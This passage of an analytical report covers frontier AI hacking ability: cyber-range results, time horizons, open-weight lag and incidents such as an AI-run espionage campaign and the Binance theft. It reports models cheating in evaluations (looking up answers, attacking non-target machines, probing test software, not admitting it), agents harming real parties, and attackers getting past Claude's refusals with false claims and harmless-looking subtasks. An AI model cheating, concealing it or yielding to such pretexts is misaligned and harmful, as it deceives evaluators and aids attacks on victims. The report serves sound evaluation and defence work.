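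The equal risks in the table would therefore need different policies. With 20 cyberattacks a year, a government can require better security and change course if the number has not fallen a year later. Victims can buy insurance, and a failed policy costs perhaps a few billion dollars before someone corrects it. With the epidemic, a single failure costs $10 trillion, so the money has to go into prevention and preparation, such as restricting access to dangerous help and stockpiling protective equipment. Officials must spend it without knowing whether it is working.

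Experience is also a poor guide to how likely the rare event is. If the true chance of an epidemic is one in 1,000 a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 99%. If the danger is ten times greater, that chance is still about 90%. A decade without an attack would give officials very little evidence about which estimate was right. Yet the higher estimate makes the epidemic ten times as important as all the cyberattacks together, while the lower one in the table makes it a tenth as important.

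Real estimates are easily uncertain enough to change how these risks rank. Righetti put the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to about 1% if AI became a capable coach for laboratory work and planning and nobody added further protection. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the 90% range for the higher figure ran from 1,200 to 305,000, about a 250-fold spread. Six subject experts and five specialist forecasters reviewed the model and gave broadly similar middle estimates, also with very wide ranges. Righetti pointed out that experts on nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents had used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

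A separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. That fivefold increase alone would be enough to change the order of many risk rankings.

For AI policy, it is more useful to compare how much harm AI *adds* to each risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises the number of cyberattacks in the table from 20 to 24 a year and doubles the chance of the epidemic. The added harm is $2 billion a year from cyberattacks and $10 billion from the epidemic, although the two risks were equal to begin with. This comparison alone can't determine where money should go, because a cheap measure against the smaller risk may prevent more harm than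 an expensive one against the larger.

Official methods of ranking disasters probably give more weight to frequent events than to rare ones. Mamuji and Etkin examined the plans of all 50 American states and 13 Canadian provinces and territories, together with nine national risk registers. They concluded that many emergency agencies underestimate risk, partly because their methods handle rare events badly. Biological weapons are an exception to this pattern, since they appear on almost every official list of AI risks.

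### Why cyber moved ahead in 2026

The events of 2026 changed how soon officials had to act and how much they could do, but they did not make the worst cyberattack deadlier than the worst epidemic. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* observes that policymakers often respond to AI only after a particular release or demonstration surprises them. Mythos was such a surprise, though Meserole argued that it should not have been, because models' hacking ability had been improving steadily for nearly two years, so the sudden change was partly one of attention.

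Governments also have more evidence about hacking, because companies and agencies record attacks every day. Hersman calls these attacks "common and fairly predictable", whereas biological cases are rare. An AI model can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and use that code without anyone entering a laboratory. According to SecureBio, it was easier to define in advance when a model becomes dangerous in hacking than it will be in biology, where a model can help to many different degrees and most of the work is physical. Although hacking is common, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which appeared in October, still treated the first major terrorist attack using AI, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a future event.

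Governments also have reason to move early because defenders can use the same ability. If a software company uses a model to find a flaw and its customers install the repair, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw against them, even with better models. Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to Mythos for this purpose, and Trump's order tried to make such access routine. Under the order, developers can volunteer to let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, who then get it before the public. Biology has no equivalent of a software update. Even after researchers learn that a pathogen is dangerous, a vaccine requires trials, factories and people willing to take it.

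This head start doesn't last. CyberScoop reported that the Five Eyes agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, despite developers' attempts to restrict them. Many owners of old equipment cannot install repairs that quickly. In September, the US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, described governments as "buying time". He thought AI had exposed long-standing security weaknesses more than it had created new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). That supports acting on cyber first, since the repairs were overdue anyway, but only as a matter of timing. Hersman expects that cyber threats "won't take center stage for long" and that biology will be harder, because government and industry have no established way to share information about it.

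### Do governments just choose what they can measure?

A critic could explain much of the official list without reference to how dangerous the risks are. On this view, security agencies look for hackers and weapons because they know about them, and they prioritise whatever they can score. When Britain renamed its institute, the AI Now Institute (2025) saw the government turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that these systems carry security risks themselves. An institute run by people from the intelligence services might well miss those risks, or at least be slow to publicise them.

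Convenience can also distort priorities within a field. Moulange argued that biological testing had concentrated on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. AI may help trained scientists most, but they are harder to recruit. In that case, a laboratory could run careful experiments for years and learn mostly about attackers whom AI helps less.

The objection accounts well for "demonstrable risks" and for an order that measures only cyber ability. It accounts less well for biology, which has stayed on the American and British lists even though it is difficult and expensive to measure. The long history of weapons agencies may explain part of that, but so may the number of people an epidemic could kill. The objection explains infrastructure even less well, because governments have regulated power and water for generations without creating a separate test of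 what AI could do to them.

Measurement still matters because delaying or restricting a model costs its developer money and deprives other people of a useful tool, so officials should have evidence that others can examine. The events of June 2026 show what happens without such evidence. According to SecureBio, officials conveyed their doubts about the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, in informal talks. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign users, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. Officials later lifted the restrictions. An agreed test would have let both sides state a reason for their position, even though it would not have ended the disagreement.

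This reply works best for decisions that impose something on a company. It is much weaker for decisions about what to study, because research and preparation cost less and restrict nobody. It can also become circular, because if a risk must be demonstrable before it receives money, nobody will pay for the work that might demonstrate it. Hacking, for example, is measurable today partly because governments and companies spent years building test networks and hiring people who could judge the results. The British institute partly avoided this problem by mapping how a model's abilities could lead to real harm and then designing tests to match, though it admitted that it sometimes had to test a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

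A score also measures only a model's ability. To estimate expected deaths from it, Righetti had to make several further assumptions about intent, policing and the spread of disease. The American threshold for covered frontier models is classified, so the public cannot check the measurement that is supposed to justify the decision, although a developer may learn why its model crossed the threshold.

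## How is a model's hacking ability tested, and how strong is it?

Tests of hacking ability range from written questions to simulated attacks on a whole company network. More realistic tests cost more to build and run, but the best models now do so well on the simpler ones that their scores are not very informative. Most of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), partly because the American benchmark for covered frontier models is classified. In AISI results published on 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated network in every run that finished.

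### Questions and puzzles

The quickest method is to ask a model hundreds of questions and have a program mark the answers, as AISI was already doing in 2024. The questions might cover common software flaws or how a network protocol works. A high score shows that the model knows the subject, but not whether it could carry out an attack.

A *capture-the-flag task* is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden piece of text called the flag. To find it, the model might have to exploit a flaw in a website, break weak encryption or work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Marking is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't.

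AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* grades 70 of these tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

Scores have risen quickly at every level. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. In a later comparison reported by The Decoder, Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher,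 but within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. Every current frontier model had been solving all the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

These puzzles leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. The solver knows that there is a flaw that can be found, whereas a real intruder may spend days on a system with no usable flaw. Each puzzle also tests a single skill, but an intruder has to combine many, using what they find on one machine to get into the next.

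### Flaws in real software

Some tests use software that people run in practice. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a known flaw and must write an *exploit*, which is code that takes advantage of that flaw. CAISI (2026), the US testing centre under its earlier name, used this benchmark in a joint assessment with AISI.

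ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, from crashing the program up to running code of the attacker's choice. A crash is usually a nuisance, but running arbitrary code can give an attacker control. In July 2026, the strongest models reached the top level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The benchmark supplies the flaw, so the model doesn't have to find one. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, found two previously unknown flaws during an exploit test and used them in its attack, according to OpenAI statements quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI then began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers.

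Two other assessments of GPT-6 Astra are harder to reconcile. OpenAI rated the model's cyber ability "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The security company Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but had not succeeded against "fully hardened" ones. Both findings could be true, because "well-protected" and "fully hardened" may describe different levels of defence, and testers have no common scale for them.

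Tests like these use realistic software but usually cover only one program. An attacker who takes over one employee's browser still has to find valuable data, get logins with more access and reach important machines.

### Simulated networks

A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which a model can safely try all these stages. In late 2025 models were still poor at this. One of AISI's ranges had nine flags to find in sequence. AISI tested models on the first three, and they increasingly found the easiest one but seldom the other two.

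AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small corporate network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and has to find weaknesses, steal logins and move from machine to machine through 32 steps. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers count the steps a model completes, so they can see how far it got even if it didn't finish.

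In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Developers keep training a model after outsiders first test it, so an evaluation can be out of date even if the model's name hasn't changed.

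With only ten attempts, these success rates are rough. Six successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and 3 in 10 with one from 7% to 65% (95% confidence intervals). Both models can complete the attack, but the results are weak evidence that one is better at it.

Completing The Last Ones does not show that a model could break into a well-run company. AISI designed the network to have a route through it. The network had no defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

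### The Zero Energy range

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that monitors each computer for attacks, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that, unlike The Last Ones, this range has no deliberately planted way in.

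The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research area. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

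| Range | Main features | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended, with a planted route | Mythos Preview (newer version) 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Undefended, with industrial equipment | Mythos Preview (newer version) 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security, with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 finished runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

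The two models also succeeded in a way that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. This suggests that the models were doing security research and are unlikely to have relied on memorised solutions.

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched less than three months earlier. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

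*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats about this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The computers were running automatic protection, but no security team was there to respond to alerts. The testers had to turn off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and kept all its systems on site, while most organisations rely on cloud services.

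The range also had a router configuration mistake that made the task easier than AISI had intended. It let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the mistake alone probably did not make the task easy. Real networks contain configuration mistakes too, though not necessarily ones this serious.

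On the day AISI published the results, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The evidence supports that warning for networks that nobody is monitoring. It is less informative about networks with an alert security team, which would have had several hours to notice the intruder in even the fastest run.

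### Measuring ability in hours

AISI also combines its puzzle results into a single number, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each task a length. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
2. Run the model on all the tasks with a fixed computing budget. AISI allows 2.5 million *tokens* per task, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
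3. Work out how the model's success rate changes as tasks get longer.
4. Find the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

If a model solves 95% of five-minute tasks, 80% of 16-minute tasks and 30% of two-hour tasks, its time horizon at 80% reliability is 16 minutes. AISI reported that time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the 95% and 30% figures are invented for this example.

The 16 minutes is how long a human expert would take, and the model may be faster or slower. A time horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do every shorter task, because AI fails at some tasks that people find quick and succeeds at others that people find hard.

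The choice of 80% also matters because an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a system that nearly always works, though an employer might want one. If a model has a 30% chance of completing an attack and each attempt is independent, five attempts give it an 83% chance of at least one success. Each attempt also raises the chance that the defender notices, so retrying helps the attacker most where nobody is watching.

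To measure progress, AISI plots the time horizons of the best models against time and estimates how long they take to double. In November 2025 its estimate was eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason step by step began to appear. The growth over a year follows from dividing 12 months by the doubling time:

growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

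A horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8 times in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 5.9 times. A 16-minute horizon would become 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would be about 2 hours and more than 9 hours, respectively.

AISI checked whether one unusual model caused the faster estimate. With any single model left out, the doubling time was between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. Results from METR, a research organisation, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, a related skill. This agreement makes the general pace more credible, though both sets of results rely on estimates of how long people would take to do the tasks.

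Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then considerably better than either trend implied. With a doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. Within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day, but the improvement was still much faster than the trend.

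AISI could not say whether this was a single leap or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so a model that solves them all could have a time horizon of 13 hours or 300. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to build each one and ideally pay experts to spend days solving it.

### What distorts the scores

Testers limit how much computing a model can use to keep costs down and make results comparable, but the limit lowers the model's score. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which studied the question with Irregular, the limit used to make little difference because models soon got stuck and wasted most of any extra computing. Newer models can recover from mistakes and keep making progress. The Decoder reported that no model AISI tested could solve The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, 12 times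 the budget AISI allows for a puzzle in its time-horizon tests. If testers had stopped every run at that smaller budget, they would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

Newer models also gain more from extra computing than older ones do, a pattern the AI Security Institute (AISI) found in software engineering and mathematics too. A fixed token limit can therefore understate both what the latest model can do and how much it has improved on earlier ones. But AISI needs its 2.5-million-token limit to calculate time horizons for the latest models, because without it they would solve nearly every task. Results with large token budgets are a better guide to whether a model is dangerous, since a well-funded attacker won't stop at 2.5 million tokens.

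A model's score also depends on its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and instructions and organises its work. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, which raised its score by almost ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. A developer or attacker could make the same kind of improvement after an official test, without changing the model.

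The lack of defenders has the opposite effect, making models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-defended organisation. In a range without a security team, nobody responds to the alarms a model sets off. Irregular's results suggest that this matters a great deal. It scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% on evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, although Astra solved Zero Energy in every finished run and Sol never did. If Irregular's measure is a good one, the newer model is much better at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden.

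Cheating can also raise scores. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope. In July 2026, AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked had attempted to cheat. Common methods were searching the internet for the solution, attacking a computer other than the target and probing the test software for the answer. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with a model's capability, and AISI thought the details of each model's training mattered more.

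AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and tested that monitor against examples that people had found. The monitor can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. Asking the models was unreliable because they did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

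An attempt to cheat distorts a score only if it works and nobody catches it. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the published results. There is less reason to trust scores from tests that nobody checks as carefully. CAISI reviewed its past records and found models that had successfully cheated, including some that had looked up published answers to capture-the-flag tasks. AISI says cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

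This problem is difficult to avoid because cutting off the internet prevents a model not only from looking up the answer, but also from reading the manuals that a real intruder would use. The AI Security Institute has allowed internet access in some tests because a human attacker would have it, though in one of them agents took harmful action against real people and organisations.

Cheating is also hard to define in a hacking test, because the test rewards finding routes that the designer did not foresee. Zero Energy had no official route, so AISI could not reject a solution just because it was unexpected. The models used the faulty router as an unintended shortcut, but AISI still counted those runs as solutions and disclosed the fault.

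A single test score can understate a model's ability at one part of an attack and overstate it at another. With a small computing budget, the model might miss a difficult flaw that it could find with a larger one. If the test has no defenders, the score won't reflect the model's inability to work without being detected.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI estimates the lag of an open-weight model by finding the closed model that performs most like it and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it concluded that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

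The shorter figure came from the puzzles, where GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The longer figure came from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treated the ranges as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the puzzles, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. An open-weight model may therefore be close to the frontier in individual skills but much less able to carry out a long attack.

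Open-weight models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times. The extra attempts would help with tasks the model sometimes completes, but would help little if it always gets stuck at the same step.

Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The answer to how far it lagged depended on the test:

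| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model could run its own code | Not given here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |

The figure of 76% for the leading models comes from The Decoder's account of the assessment. Kimi K3 performed clearly worse than the leading models on the hardest exploits. But it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. One success in ten is weak evidence of reliability, since the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. Still, it shows that a model intended for public download could attack a small, weakly defended network from start to finish.

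Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against such requests, but the assessors had switched them off for the comparison.

The joint assessment was preliminary. Its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability used only ExploitBench, while its estimates for the other models used more kinds of task. A model that is weak at attacking browsers might be better at attacking websites.

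Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer to the leading models of a few months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and its weights in November. This lag had stayed broadly the same since July, but the models that anyone could download had become considerably better at hacking.

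### What the lag means for restrictions on closed models

Restricting only closed models can delay the spread of an ability but probably can't prevent it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they would reach the level of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. This projection relies on past lags, and AISI has cautioned that those lags don't show whether open-weight developers will match the most recent jumps. Open-weight models may take longer on Zero Energy, as Kimi K3 did on the hardest exploits.

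If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind the frontier model can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. Even if the lag stayed constant in months, open-weight models could become steadily more dangerous to networks whose defences had not improved.

A delay of a few months still helps if defenders use it, and the 30 days of early access under the US order of June 2026 fit well within that time. A policy that only withheld the closed model from everyone would waste the delay, because defenders couldn't use the model either.

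If some open-weight developers rely on distillation, limiting access to closed models' answers could also lengthen their lag behind closed models. It would not affect the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Many attackers don't need the most capable model. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and attributed much of it to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers give attackers access to closed models too. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, so keeping the newest closed models from the public would have done little to stop them. Fixing those weaknesses would protect an organisation whichever kind of model an attacker used.

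## What has AI changed in real cyberattacks and in defence?

AI has made familiar kinds of cyberattack faster and cheaper, and it has helped software makers find flaws in their own products. These effects are much harder to measure than a model's performance in a simulated network, because attackers rarely reveal their tools and victims can often see what an intruder did but not how much of it was done by AI.

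### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on companies and governments. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

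Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People made the main decisions.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Surveying networks | Mapped systems and looked for weak points, on several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested the attack code | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
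| Moving through the network | Collected logins and tried them on other systems | Approved the use of stolen logins |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval.

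Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the hackers told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software, so the group's contribution was mainly the software that let Claude operate them.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

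Some outside security researchers disputed how independently Claude had worked. Anthropic's account is hard to check because it names no victims and includes none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators could look for. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of its activity. The company could see only what happened inside Claude, so it may have missed work the hackers did elsewhere. A share of the work is also a poor measure of importance, because choosing the right target takes little time but can decide whether an operation is worth anything.

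Even with those doubts, the campaign suggests that tests of models working alone can miss what they could do with a little human help. In late 2025, models working alone seldom got far in UK AISI's simulated networks, but a few minutes of human judgement at the right moments may have been enough to get a model of that period into real networks.

### What Mythos found in real software

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had already found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Sceptics thought the alarm about Mythos was excessive, pointing out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

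The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It considered finding a flaw separately from writing code to exploit it, because an attacker needs both skills.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The sceptics' comparison had been fair for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much better. Several of the tests first used were also too easy to separate the two models.

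The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models over the same period, and a company that searches much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. The security start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos.

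The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos examined it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

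Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Mythos can often write a working exploit for a flaw it suspects, which proves that the flaw is real. This saves a lot of work, because an engineer may need hours to dismiss a convincing but false report. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, described the same benefit, along with much faster scanning of large amounts of code, in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

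It is less clear how much skill a user needs. A person quoted by Insurance Journal said that Mythos could find more than earlier models while needing less detailed instructions, which would help beginners. But *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users told Axios they still needed skilled people to direct such models and check the results. A beginner may therefore be able to start a search but struggle to use the results.

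### Senator Warner's statement about classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He said General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the Pentagon's Cyber Command, had told him this. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim.

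Later reports supported a narrower version. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) relayed an Associated Press report that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems during a testing exercise. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reported that US officials said the model had found the flaws quickly and had not exploited them.

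The two versions describe very different abilities. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so an outsider would have to get inside before exploiting a flaw there. If the testers gave Mythos the software to examine, it didn't have to get inside first.

Warner was also relaying a private conversation, and the public doesn't know which systems the testers used or what access they gave the model. The blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, on Virtual Uncle, noted that Warner's quoted words did not mention a test. Its author guessed, plausibly, that an authorised team had attacked copies of the systems.

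Warner's statement is good evidence that senior officials were alarmed, but weak evidence of what Mythos could do against a live, defended network. UK AISI's tests that spring had also left that question open, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit. The institute's December results with newer models are more informative because it published the test conditions.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking campaign known as TraderTraitor, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denied it.

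People connected the theft with AI before Binance had published its findings. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted a warning that many AI attacks would follow. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking much easier, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) treated his remark as an explanation of the theft. A South Korean lawyer, Lee Kwang-wook (2026), wrote that the use of AI was unconfirmed but likely, given how hard such an exchange should be to break into. That inference is weak, because American authorities had linked the same campaign to earlier large thefts.

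Binance's report, published on 3 November, described five months of patient work. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence:

- In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned about his colleagues.
- In September they offered another engineer a job at a company that didn't exist. After several interviews, he downloaded a coding test containing malicious software.
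- On 20 October they used his computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take over the systems of two wallet developers.
- Nine days later they used stolen logins to send a malicious script to the service that authorises withdrawals, and emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought the only new thing about the Binance hack was that the company's own AI played a part. "None of it required a model," Segal said of the other steps, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

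Segal may well be right, but an attack can use AI without requiring it. The hackers could have had a model write the fake recruiter's messages or the malicious code, and Binance's computers would have shown only the finished text or code. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that after the theft they moved the money through thousands of transactions that looked automated, but ordinary scripts can do that too. Even the importance of the internal tool depends on whether the hackers could have reached those two developers another way. Perhaps they could have, though more slowly, because they already controlled a colleague's computer.

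The evidence is clearer in some cases because investigators had better records. Anthropic had its own model's logs, and Dragos had the Monterrey intruder's files. Victims usually have neither, so any count of "AI attacks" will include too many incidents where commentators assumed AI was involved and miss others where it left no trace.

The theft does show that a company's own AI tools can become part of an attack. An assistant that can search files and change systems is useful to anyone who takes over an employee's account. Lee recommended giving each tool only the permissions it needs, granting read and write access separately, and keeping a way to disable the tool immediately.

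### Breaking encryption keys

AI has also helped people attack the encryption that protects data, rather than flaws in the software around it. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on a large number that is the product of two primes. The product can be public, but only the key's owner should know the primes. It is easy to find that 3,233 is 53 times 61, but factoring a number with hundreds of digits takes an enormous amount of computation. Anyone who succeeds can read messages meant for the owner.

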